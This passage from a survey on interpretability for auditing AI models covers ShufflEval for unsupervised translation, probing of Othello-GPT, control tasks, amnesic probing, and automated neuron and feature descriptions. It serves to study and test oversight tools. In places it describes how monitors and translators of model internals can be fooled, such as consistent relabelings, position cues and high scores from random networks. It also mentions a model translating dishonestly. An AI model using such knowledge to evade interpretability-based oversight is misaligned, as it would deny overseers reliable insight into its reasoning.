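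The control with Chinese captions shows that a BLEU score of this size doesn't guarantee an accurate translation. One Chinese caption describes two zebras strolling across grassland, and the system translated it as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field." Anyone who reads Chinese can see that the translator made a mistake. With an agent message, nobody could tell whether the translator was wrong or the message didn't distinguish zebras from elephants. Levy and colleagues say that the similar scores for Chinese and the agent languages strengthen their confidence in the method, but a translator with scores at this level can still get the animal wrong.

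The control with untrained agents is also weaker than it looks. Translations of their messages scored 100% on a measure of how much of the wording was absent from the training text, so they probably weren't normal captions. Bad English alone could explain a BLEU score near zero. Scoring the fluent translations against the captions of a different photo would be more informative, since a generic caption will match many photos to some extent. Denamganaï uses a similar control for monitors that read translated activations, replacing the evidence with evidence from another conversation, because a monitor can score above chance without using its evidence.

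The English collection also suited the task unusually well because it described the same photos the agents were playing with. *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* (2020) reports that, over repeated runs, an unsupervised French-to-English system averaged 49 BLEU when its French and English collections came from the same parallel text, and 8 when they came from different domains, with some runs scoring zero. An auditor who doesn't know what the agents are talking about can't choose a matching collection and has no captions to score the translation against, so she would have only the English output to judge it by.

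### Testing whether the order makes sense

Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, propose a way to test a translator from its output alone. They have whales in mind. The usual alternative is to play sounds to the animals and watch how they react, which can harm them. Their test, *ShufflEval*, has four steps:

1. Split the source into segments, such as the turns of a conversation.
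2. Translate each segment separately, without showing the translator the others.
3. Show a judge the translations in their true order and in a random order, and ask which reads more naturally.
4. Repeat with other random orders. The score is the share of comparisons that the true order wins.

Guessing would score 0.5. Six segments have 719 wrong orders, so Paradise and colleagues sampled ten. They ran each comparison twice, swapping which version came first, because some judges favor the first one they read. Their judge was the language model GPT-5, which picked the true order 96% of the time on untranslated opening paragraphs from 100 English Wikipedia articles. GPT-3.5 was right only 61% of the time, so the test has only recently become practical without human judges.

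The second step is the important one because a translator that invents a whole article can make its parts fit together. If it is given one paragraph at a time, it has no access to what it invented for the others, so the parts will fit only if something in the source paragraphs makes them fit.

Paradise and colleagues illustrate this with a Wikipedia article in Santali, an Indian language, about a railway line in Patna. Given the whole article, GPT-3.5 produced an essay about wild animals and GPT-4 wrote about the Sarna religion. Both are reasonably coherent, and a reader who doesn't know Santali would have no reason to suspect that the article is about a railway. When GPT-3.5 translated the paragraphs separately, it wrote about forest fires, a Santal uprising, social injustice, tribal government, a thirsty crow and a tiger. GPT-4's paragraph translations mentioned a famine and the International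 Day of the Disappeared, while GPT-5's were about the railway.

A language model that rated each whole translation by itself would not have caught this. GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on such a rating, and more than 94% of each model's translations got at least 90 out of 100. Yet many of GPT-4o-mini's highly rated translations scored zero when a judge compared them with the English version of the article.

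### How well the shuffle test tracks accuracy

Paradise and colleagues validated the test on languages for which they had reference translations. Fifteen language models translated 100 Wikipedia articles from ten languages with little written material online. GPT-4 then scored each translation against the English article, and the researchers compared these scores with ShufflEval's.

Over all 1,500 combinations of article and translator, the correlation was 0.54. Averaging the scores for each translator raised it to 0.96, and averaging them for each language raised it to 0.86. ShufflEval is therefore good at ranking translators over many texts, but a high score for one text is weak evidence that its translation is right. Some of the disagreement comes from the references, because Wikipedia articles in different languages are not exact translations of each other.

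A second experiment used ten languages that GPT-5 had invented for imaginary aliens. The translators received a long description of each language and its speakers. The correlations were 0.78 by translator and 0.94 by language. GPT-5 also wrote the alien texts and their English references, judged the orderings, and served as one of the translators, so a truly unknown language might give worse results.

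A translator can also stay on topic but get facts wrong. In one of GPT-5's translations of the Santali article, a railway minister has two new roads built in 1962–63, and in another he renews the railway line. At least one translation is wrong, but the paragraphs come in a sensible order in both.

### Why more text should help

Goldwasser and colleagues give theoretical reasons to think that a learner can identify the right translator by how plausible its translations are. Their learner has a set Θ of candidate translators and a *prior*, such as a language model, that assigns a probability to every English text. It translates *m* source texts with every candidate and keeps the candidate whose translations are most probable overall. A candidate's error is the share of source texts it translates differently from the true translator.

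One of their two models assumes that some texts are nonsense in any language, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". Each text has probability α of being nonsense, and the remaining ones are equally likely. With at least 99% probability, the error is then at most a constant times

ln|Θ| / (α · min(m, |T|))

Here |Θ| is the number of candidates and |T| is the number of texts in the source language before nonsense is removed. The error bound falls as the language becomes richer and as the two languages share more nonsense, and it rises with the number of candidates.

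A wrong translator risks producing nonsense each time it translates a text. If it does so on 1% of source texts, its chance of getting through 1,000 of them undetected is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If there aren't too many candidate translators, all the bad ones will probably fail. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a translator that turns "reef" into "ocean basin". One sentence may still sound fine, but eventually the translator will produce one in which sea turtles live in the deep basin, to which a language model assigns a low probability.

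The second model resembles the Welsh example, with facts linking pairs of things. One term in its error bound is proportional to log n / (α²d), where *n* is the number of things English can name, *d* is the average number of facts about each, and α is now how far the two languages agree on the facts. More source text doesn't shrink this term, because more sentences about the same facts can't decide between two translations that both fit them.

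These results need strong assumptions. The true translator must be among the candidates, no two source texts may have the same translation, and the learner must have unlimited computing power. In the nonsense model, the prior must also never rule out a true translation. Goldwasser and colleagues tested the theorems only on small artificial languages. The agents in the photo games fit the theory poorly. At most 7% of their test messages hadn't appeared in training, so their language is small, and if it describes camera angles, it shares little with English captions.

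### How a wrong translation keeps its order

The theorems also assume that which texts are implausible is random and independent of the candidate translators. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an adversary who knew which texts were plausible could choose a wrong translator that never produces an implausible one. Such translators can also exist without an adversary. Swapping "left" and "right", for example, leaves most texts as plausible as before, and Goldwasser and colleagues mention this swap as an ambiguity that only supervision can resolve.

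*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (2026) states the general problem for unpaired data. Let *g* be the correct translator, and let *m* be a rearrangement of the source texts that leaves all their frequencies unchanged. Applying *m* and then *g* produces output with the same statistics as *g* alone, so comparing the collections of source and target texts cannot distinguish the two translators. The remedy in the title, a single alignment, adds information from outside those collections.

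ShufflEval also checks how segments follow one another, but a consistent relabeling can preserve those connections too. Paradise and colleagues made up a conversation between whales to show where their test should work. A young whale wants to dive, and its mother replies that they surfaced only ten breaths ago. The young whale says it was fifty, and the mother answers that they will go in ten more. If the whales count in heartbeats and the translator always writes "breaths", every duration is wrong, but shuffling the conversation makes it no more or less coherent than it would with the right unit.

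Smaller errors are even harder to catch. In the blog post *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines two AI systems arguing over whether the Klingon word "qapla" means "great success" or "minor success". Each passage provides only a little evidence, and the systems would have to agree about the surrounding words before they could interpret it.

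A translator can also get the order right by detecting only the position of each segment. Paradise and colleagues give the example of segments that begin with increasing numbers. A translator that understood only the numbers could get a perfect score, though they say anyone who read the output would notice. Other clues to position would be less obvious. If an agent's first and last messages have a recognizable form, a translator could write a greeting for one, a farewell for the other, and invent small talk for the messages in between. One could test for this by replacing the third message of a conversation with the third message of another. A translator that relies on position would produce an equally coherent conversation, while an accurate translation should become incoherent at the replaced message.

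Many agent messages have no meaningful order. In the photo games, each round uses a new photo unrelated to the last, so a perfect translator would score 0.5, the same as one that invents everything. Paradise and colleagues acknowledge this limitation with the example of a conversation between cows that consists almost entirely of "I'm here. Where are you?" A low score is therefore evidence against a translator only if we already know that the source has a connected meaning.

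Some newer agent languages may be better suited to the test. In *GlossoGen* (2026), language models handle a simulated emergency over many turns with a limited communication budget. Under some conditions, they invent non-English languages with grammatical rules, which other models can learn. A model that has learned one of these languages can presumably also write English, so it is the closest thing yet to a bilingual speaker. But no person can judge whether such a model is translating honestly, which is the problem Christiano's post describes for a model fluent in both languages.

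When coherence isn't enough, Paradise and colleagues suggest checking translations against observations, such as where the animals were and what they were eating. These observations are hard to collect for whales but easy to collect for software agents in a game.

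## A board position read from inside a game-playing network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a language model on Othello games and tried to read the position of the discs from its activations. The list of moves determines the position, so they could check every reading with a short program.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same color, and every trapped disc changes color. Four discs start in the center, leaving 60 squares to play on. The network, Othello-GPT, received each game as a list of the squares played and learned to predict the next square. It got no information about boards, colors or captures.

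Othello-GPT has eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports that it has 25.3 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Li and colleagues showed that it had not simply memorized games by leaving one of the four possible opening moves out of the training games, which still gave an error rate of only 0.02%.

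### Training a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts one chosen property from an activation. To build one for a single square, Li and colleagues ran Othello-GPT on many partial games and saved the activation at the last move of each. They labeled each activation with the square's true state (black, white or empty). They then trained the probe on 80% of these pairs and tested it on the rest, leaving Othello-GPT unchanged.

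For each label, a *linear* probe multiplies each of the 512 numbers by a weight specific to that label and adds up the results. It then picks the label with the highest total. A *nonlinear* probe first passes the activation through a small hidden layer, so it can also use combinations, such as counting a high value for one number only when another number is low.

The best linear probe got 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% error of a linear probe on an untrained network with random weights. The nonlinear probes got only 1.7% wrong at the seventh layer, compared with at least 25.4% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

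Training a probe requires labels, so someone must already know the answers for the training examples. Those answers are easy to get in Othello, but not for a question like whether a model suspects it is being tested.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

The conclusion about linear form depended on the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network but labeled each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy. With the labels "black" and "white", their linear probes reached at most 75.0%, while nonlinear probes reached 98.7%.

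To see why the labels matter, suppose one direction in the activation has the value +1 when a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. On Black's turns, +1 means a black disc, and on White's turns it means a white one. To recover the color, a probe has to reverse the sign on every other move. A linear probe can't do this because it only adds up weighted numbers, and reversing the sign this way means multiplying one number by another. A nonlinear probe can learn the conversion. The network doesn't need it because the rules are the same for both players.

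So the poor linear result was real, but it showed only that the network doesn't store *absolute color* in a linear form. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Their example is a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents the squared distance that appears in Newton's law of gravity.

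This is a problem for any translator with a fixed vocabulary. A low score may mean that the information is missing or that the labels divide it up wrongly, and a high score doesn't show that the labels are complete. Nanda and colleagues later found that the discs flipped by the latest move were also linearly readable. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) finds further structure that the separate probes for each square had missed.

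### Editing the encoded board

A probe's accuracy shows a correlation between activations and the board. Li and colleagues ran an intervention test to find out whether the board information affects the moves. They took a partial game, kept the input moves the same, and changed the activation until the probe's output for one square switched to a different state. If the network uses the information decoded by the probe to choose moves, it should now predict moves that are legal on the edited board.

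They made the change by gradient descent, the method that normally trains a network's weights. Here the weights stayed fixed and the activation *x* moved in small steps toward the edited board *B′*:

x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

*L* measures how far the probe's output *p*(x) is from *B′*, and α sets the size of the step. Editing one layer was not enough, because later layers also draw on unedited information from earlier moves. In one example, the layer after the edit restored the original disc. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen starting point to the last. If an edit to a single layer fails, that is weak evidence against a translation.

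The researchers counted the legal moves on the edited board, took the same number of the network's top predictions, and added up the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 positions that can occur in play, the average was 0.12 errors, against 2.68 with no edit. They also tried 1,000 edited boards that no legal game can reach, so the network could not have memorized replies to them. The average there was 0.06 errors, against 2.59 with no edit.

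Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activation at each layer. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 with no edit, and erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73.

This is much stronger evidence than the substitution tests on agent messages. The direction added for a given square and label is always the same, but the moves it should make legal depend on all the other discs. A direction that encoded only "this move is legal" would not produce the right changes across 1,000 different positions. The swapped translator from the four-symbol example would also fail, because exchanging "mine" and "yours" would predict the wrong legal moves.

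A successful edit shows that a direction is close enough to work, but somewhat different directions can also pass the test. *MetaOthello* (2026) repeated the test on networks trained on two games with different rules at once. Probes fitted to one game edited the other game's board almost as well as that game's own probes, even where the two sets of weights were only moderately similar.

### How a good probe score can mislead

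Because the moves determine the board, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello and work out the position from just a list of moves in the activation. Its score would then reflect the probe's abilities rather than anything the network had computed. Li and colleagues' test on an untrained network is a partial check on this, since their nonlinear probes did badly there.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a more direct check. They studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they built a *control task* by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag out of the same 45. "Cat" might always get the tag for an adverb, whatever the sentence. No language model could have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag.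 They defined *selectivity* as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes look equally good on the real task, but the larger one could learn arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real version and 93.0% on the random one. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). This may be because word identity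 is easier to read from the first layer.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents selectivity as the answer to this problem, but selectivity covers only one kind of cheating, memorization. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that real tagging isn't like the control task. In real tagging, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorization. A probe that is bad at memorizing could still exploit some easier pattern in the input.

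Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures that possibility by predicting the property without the network. For Othello, he trained classifiers on a summary of the moves that recorded which player had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but ignored all flips. They got 80% of squares right. A linear black/white probe on Othello-GPT got only 74%, so its score is no evidence that the network computes flips.

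Garg expresses other scores as a share of the gap between the floor and a perfect score. His nonlinear black/white probe scored 89%, and (0.89 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) gives 45% of the gap. For "mine" and "yours", the floor was 81% and a linear probe scored 99%, or 92% of the gap. He trained his probes on fewer positions than the earlier studies did, so these shares are probably too low, but a better summary that roughly estimated the flips would raise the floor and lower the shares.

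The same check weakens the evidence for some probes that an auditor might want. An earlier study reported that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg got 92% to 98% from the wording of the conversations alone. Language models playing the users had written the conversations to reveal these attributes, so the scores can't show that the chatbot represents them, though it may. The text inversion problem can therefore arise even when a translator outputs only labels.

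Probes that classify statements as true or false did better. After training on comparisons between numbers, they classified statements about Spanish–English translation with 97% accuracy, while a classifier using only the wording scored 49%, no better than chance. Testing a probe on a different kind of text from its training data therefore removes many of the clues in the wording.

### Information that is present but unused

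A probe can pass all these checks and still read information the network doesn't use. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested for this by removing a property from the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and measuring how much worse its predictions became. The procedure trains a linear probe, deletes the directions it uses, and repeats this on what remains until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. The control deleted the same number of random directions.

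| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Where phrases start can be read from BERT's final activations with accuracy well above the 59% that always giving the most common answer would score. But deleting this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. An auditor could therefore be right that an activation carries the information "a phrase starts here" and still be wrong to cite it as a reason for the output. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the information in earlier layers. Deleting it did lower accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, when the words BERT had to predict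 were hidden from it.

The row for grammatical relations shows why the random control is necessary. Removing that property meant deleting 738 directions, and deleting as many at random did nearly as much damage, so most of the drop is not evidence about grammar. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) retested the method and found that random deletions hurt the main task more than targeted ones in two of three cases. Two newer removal methods did not have this problem.

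Many studies use a simpler version that deletes only the one direction a probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this can lead to the opposite error. Jiang trained small networks on tasks that included tracking whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones and tracking the combined effect of a series of reorderings. On these two tasks, deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. This small drop doesn't show that the networks didn't need the information, because the information was still there in other directions. A new probe trained on the altered activations did as well as the old one (98.8% against 98.7% in one case).

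When Jiang deleted directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had, above-chance accuracy fell by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of these two tasks and five kinds of network. Random deletions of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9%. Even this procedure removes only information that a linear probe can detect, so a nonlinear copy could remain.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. A failed probe is therefore not evidence that a state is unimportant.

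Recent work on language models distinguishes the features a probe uses from those the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks activations into many features and finds that a probe gives weight to many that barely influence behavior. Removing features that both the probe and the model use flips the output far more often than removing the same number that only the probe uses. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) found fifteen features in the small language model GPT-2 that responded strongly to particular names. The model still chose the right name in 98% of prompts after all fifteen were removed.

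### Whether the board reading has held up

The narrower claim about Othello-GPT has held up well: one can read the board linearly in terms of "mine" and "yours", and changing it changes the moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on Othello and found similar board features in all of them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) ran the check that Jiang recommends. After the removal of the probe's directions for each square, the accuracy of a retrained probe fell from 99.4% to 33%, so there was no sign of a second linear copy. (The 33% is oddly low, since always answering "empty" would score about half on ordinary positions.)

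It is less clear that the network relies mainly on the board to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the whole board first became readable with the layer where the network's predicted moves first became correct. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common toward the end. Editing the board in these later positions still worked, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. The researchers suggest that the network has several ways to find legal moves and that the board is only one of them.

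Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained on Othello use the board when they learn something new. They randomly labeled each board position 0 or 1 and trained the networks further on a small sample of games with these labels. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two move sequences that lead to the same position, and should often give different answers when the positions differ. The networks did this only weakly. They generalized more by which next moves were legal, so they tended to treat different boards as alike if the same moves were legal on both.

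This doesn't contradict the edit experiments, which scored only legal moves, the one thing the network was trained to predict. But Vafa and colleagues point out that when several descriptions of the state can be read from the activations, an ordinary probe cannot show which one the network uses. "This square holds one of my discs" can be a true reading of Othello-GPT, and even affect its next move, without reliably predicting what the network will do on another task.

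## Descriptions of neurons, scored by how well they predict firing

The probes in Othello-GPT could find only what someone had trained them to look for. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, started instead with single *neurons*, each of which computes one number per token inside a layer. For each neuron, they collected the texts that produced the highest numbers and had GPT-4 describe what those texts had in common. A neuron *fires* on a token when its number there is above zero. The OpenAI project covered all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Nobody knew the right description of any of them, so the researchers scored each description by how well it predicted when the neuron fires.

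### Simulation scoring

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure, which has three steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and show GPT-4 the 20 on which the neuron fired most strongly. GPT-4 writes a short description, such as "color-related words".
2. Give GPT-4 the description and some texts without the activations, and have it predict the neuron's activation at every token.
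3. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

This is a test of predictive sufficiency for one number at a time. (Later methods try to rebuild a whole activation from text.) If *a* is the real activation at a token, *â* the predicted one, and a bar marks an average over all tokens, the score is

r = Σ (a − ā)(â − mean of â) / √[ Σ (a − ā)² · Σ (â − mean of â)² ]

The score is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's firing, and about 0 when they are unrelated to it. The score depends only on this pattern, so predictions that are all twice the true values still score 1.

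EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for this work, gives the example of a unit that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the description is just "the word 'stop'", and the test consists of ten tokens:

| Tokens | Real activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × "stop" after "don't" | 1 | 1 |
| 2 × "stop" elsewhere | 0 | 1 |
| 6 × other words | 0 | 0 |

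The average real activation is 0.2 and the average prediction is 0.4. The numerator is 2 × (0.8 × 0.6) − 2 × (0.2 × 0.6) + 6 × (0.2 × 0.4) = 1.2. The two sums of squares are 1.6 and 2.4, so r = 1.2 / √3.84, or about 0.61, which is a respectable score even though half of the predicted firings are wrong.

The score also depends on which texts are in the test. Adding 990 tokens of other words raises it to 0.71, though the description is no better. The score rises to 1 if every "stop" in the test follows "don't".

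### What the scores looked like in 2023

In its announcement under the same title, OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 but the vast majority scored poorly. The average in layer 10 was 0.147. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models, and GPT-4's descriptions were worse than human-written ones. Bills and colleagues also considered whether a description might help the simulator through something like a private code. They found that people also preferred high-scoring descriptions, which counts against this possibility.

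The test texts for each neuron were five of its strongest examples and five random texts. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, sampled 400 of the neurons and found that GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160 on average. Chen then predicted 1 for every token in the five strongest texts and 0 for every token in the others, without using a description, and scored 0.227. GPT-4 couldn't have used this method because it wasn't told which texts were which, but the comparison shows that much of the score comes from recognizing the right kind of text, and little may come from picking out the right words.

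In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the descriptions that had scored 0.8 or more. For each description, they built one set of sentences containing things it named, to see whether the neuron fired on them, and another containing things the neuron fired on, to see whether the description covered them. The neurons fired in 64% of the cases where their descriptions implied they would (*precision*), and the descriptions covered 50% of the cases where the neurons fired (*recall*). One neuron described as "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday.

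Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. This threshold makes high recall harder to reach, because GPT-4 had seen only the strongest examples and OpenAI claimed only that the best descriptions covered those. It also makes high precision easier to reach, because even the faintest response counted as a success, yet more than a third of the predicted firings did not occur.

They show with a small calculation how such a description can get a high score. Imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000", described as "years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about half of what it names, but it loses points only if "2001" appears in the test. The five texts that activate the neuron most strongly won't include "2001" unless it happens to appear alongside "2000". If 1% of all texts contained "2001", the chance of finding it in five random texts would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about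 5%. The real share is far smaller, so the description would nearly always score perfectly.

### From neurons to features

Many neurons fire on several unrelated things, so no short description fits them. Most newer work therefore describes the *features* of a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained to approximate each activation as closely as possible with a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Each direction is a feature, and it fires on a token when the autoencoder uses it in the sum for that token. Autoencoders trained from different random starts learn partly different dictionaries.

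A large dictionary has millions of features, which makes simulation expensive. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced cheaper tests that check only whether a feature fires. In *detection*, a language model reads the description and a text and judges whether the feature fires anywhere in the text. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the text are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones the description is about. With a Llama model as the judge, scoring 100,000 features cost about $600 to $700 with either method, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 for simulation.

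Both tests include texts on which the feature does not fire, so a description that is too broad can lose points. But if those texts are random, few of them will contain a misleading "stop". Sparse autoencoder researchers now often add harder ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses texts where the feature does not fire but another feature with a similar direction does. It also has two language models from different companies write descriptions and test each other's, so that a description can't score well merely because the model that wrote it can interpret it.

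Even so, a description can score well without distinguishing its feature from others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that experts had described by hand and found that 101 shared the description "plural nouns". Notes on some of these features mention differences, such as firing mainly in scientific contexts. If two features have the same description and fire on the same test texts, detection must give them the same score. McCann proposes a test in which the judge compares a text that activates only the feature with one that activates only a close neighbor. If "plural nouns" were true of both texts, it would do no better than chance.

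Another kind of error is an arbitrary exception. A "days of the week" feature might not fire on Thursdays because a different feature covers them, a problem researchers call *feature absorption*. *DECODE* (2026) points out that tests of one feature at a time miss this problem because each feature looks coherent by itself.

### How far to trust the newer scores

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much four kinds of score changed with the choice of texts, the random sample of examples, the model writing the descriptions and their exact wording. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder did. Detection was the most stable. But even with detection, drawing a new random sample from the same texts produced a new list of the ten best-described features that overlapped with the old list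 about as much as chance would predict. Average scores hardly moved, so anyone who looked only at averages would have missed this. An auditor usually cares about a particular feature, and for her the score of a single description is a noisy measurement.

Fuzzing was unreliable in every condition, and it is also possible to score well on it without reading the descriptions. Chen examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features. Texts on which the feature fired had 1.9 marked tokens on average, while the others had 3.6. Within a test, the texts on which the feature did not fire all had the same number of marked tokens. A rule that was given this number and answered "yes" to any text with a different number got 96.9% right, averaged over the two kinds of text. The language models that read the descriptions got 83.8%.

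The models may not have been using this clue. When Chen gave both kinds of text the same distribution of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but the accuracy of the Llama judge he retested barely changed. So the earlier scores aren't necessarily wrong, but a score of 83.8% means little unless we know what score is possible without the description.

A better control is to swap descriptions between features. Chen had a commercial model predict activations on newly extracted passages of web text. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the actual activations when it used the right descriptions, and 0.013 when it used descriptions of other features. The descriptions therefore contain information about their own features, but this test doesn't establish whether that information concerns anything the network learned.

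### Features of networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested the scoring procedure on networks that had learned nothing. They copied Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the copies' trained weights with random numbers. Then they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both the originals and the copies, had a Llama model describe 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

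In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smaller models, the random versions scored lower, but often only slightly. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that did score near chance. It used the trained model but replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred, so no token had a consistent vector.

This control suggests why the random networks did so well. A random network starts from the same vector whenever a given word appears in its input, and its random layers scramble that vector without erasing it. An autoencoder can then find a direction that fires on that word, so the description "fires on the word 'river'" will accurately predict new cases. Heap and colleagues found that features of the random networks did tend to fire on one or a few distinct tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers fired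 on a wider range of tokens, as expected if they responded to something more abstract. The fuzzing score doesn't reflect this difference.

So the descriptions of the random networks' features are true of the input, and the activations do encode what they mention. But a high score isn't evidence of *learned computation*, because a network that has learned nothing can also get one. Suppose an auditor finds a feature with the description "statements about deceiving the user" and a score of 0.9. She can conclude that the feature fires on text of that kind, which she could have found by searching the transcript, but not that the model has a concept of deception, let alone that it is deceiving anyone.

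How much it helps to compare each score with the score from a random copy depends on the property. In Othello, nonlinear probes did poorly on the untrained network because no single move reveals the position, so it has to be computed. Heap and colleagues mention a similar result for chess, where sparse autoencoders found much more structure in trained networks than in random ones. Language is harder because many interesting topics have characteristic words. Heap and colleagues leave open whether autoencoders find something extra in trained language models, and claim only that average scores of this kind can't show it.

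### What a neuron does to the output

All these scores concern what makes a neuron or feature fire, and they leave out what its firing does in the network. In an example from OpenAI's announcement, a neuron that fires on periods might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The description "fires on periods" would predict the neuron's firing perfectly in both cases.

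Bills and colleagues had a second score that involved the output. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the ones GPT-4 had predicted, and measured how much GPT-2 XL's next-word probabilities changed:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation)

In this substitution test, a score of 1 means that the output stayed the same, and 0 means that the predictions were no better than always using the average. The researchers used it little because of its cost, and found that the correlation score was a reasonable stand-in. The test wouldn't settle the question about periods either, because if GPT-4 predicts the firing perfectly, the output is unchanged whether or not the description mentions what the neuron was doing.

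Huang and colleagues used an intervention test instead. If a neuron represents years, then giving it the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" while the model reads "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. They ran such tests on numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time, replacing the values of many neurons at once. They chose the neurons at random, by the scores of descriptions that mentioned the concept, or by how closely the neurons' measured activations followed the relevant words. Choosing by description worked about as well as choosing at random, except for numbers, where it was somewhat better. Choosing by measured activation worked far better than both, so some neurons did affect the answer, but choosing by description failed to find them.

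*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes features by how they affect the model's output. One method, VocabProj, multiplies a feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into scores for the next token. This gives a list of tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. The other, TokenChange, sets the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both methods, a language model then writes a description from the list of tokens.

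They compared these with ordinary descriptions written from the strongest examples, using two tests:

- **Input:** A language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the first five activate it more on average.
- **Output:** The researchers generate text with the feature turned up, and more text with each of two random features turned up instead. A language model has to say which text the description fits. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

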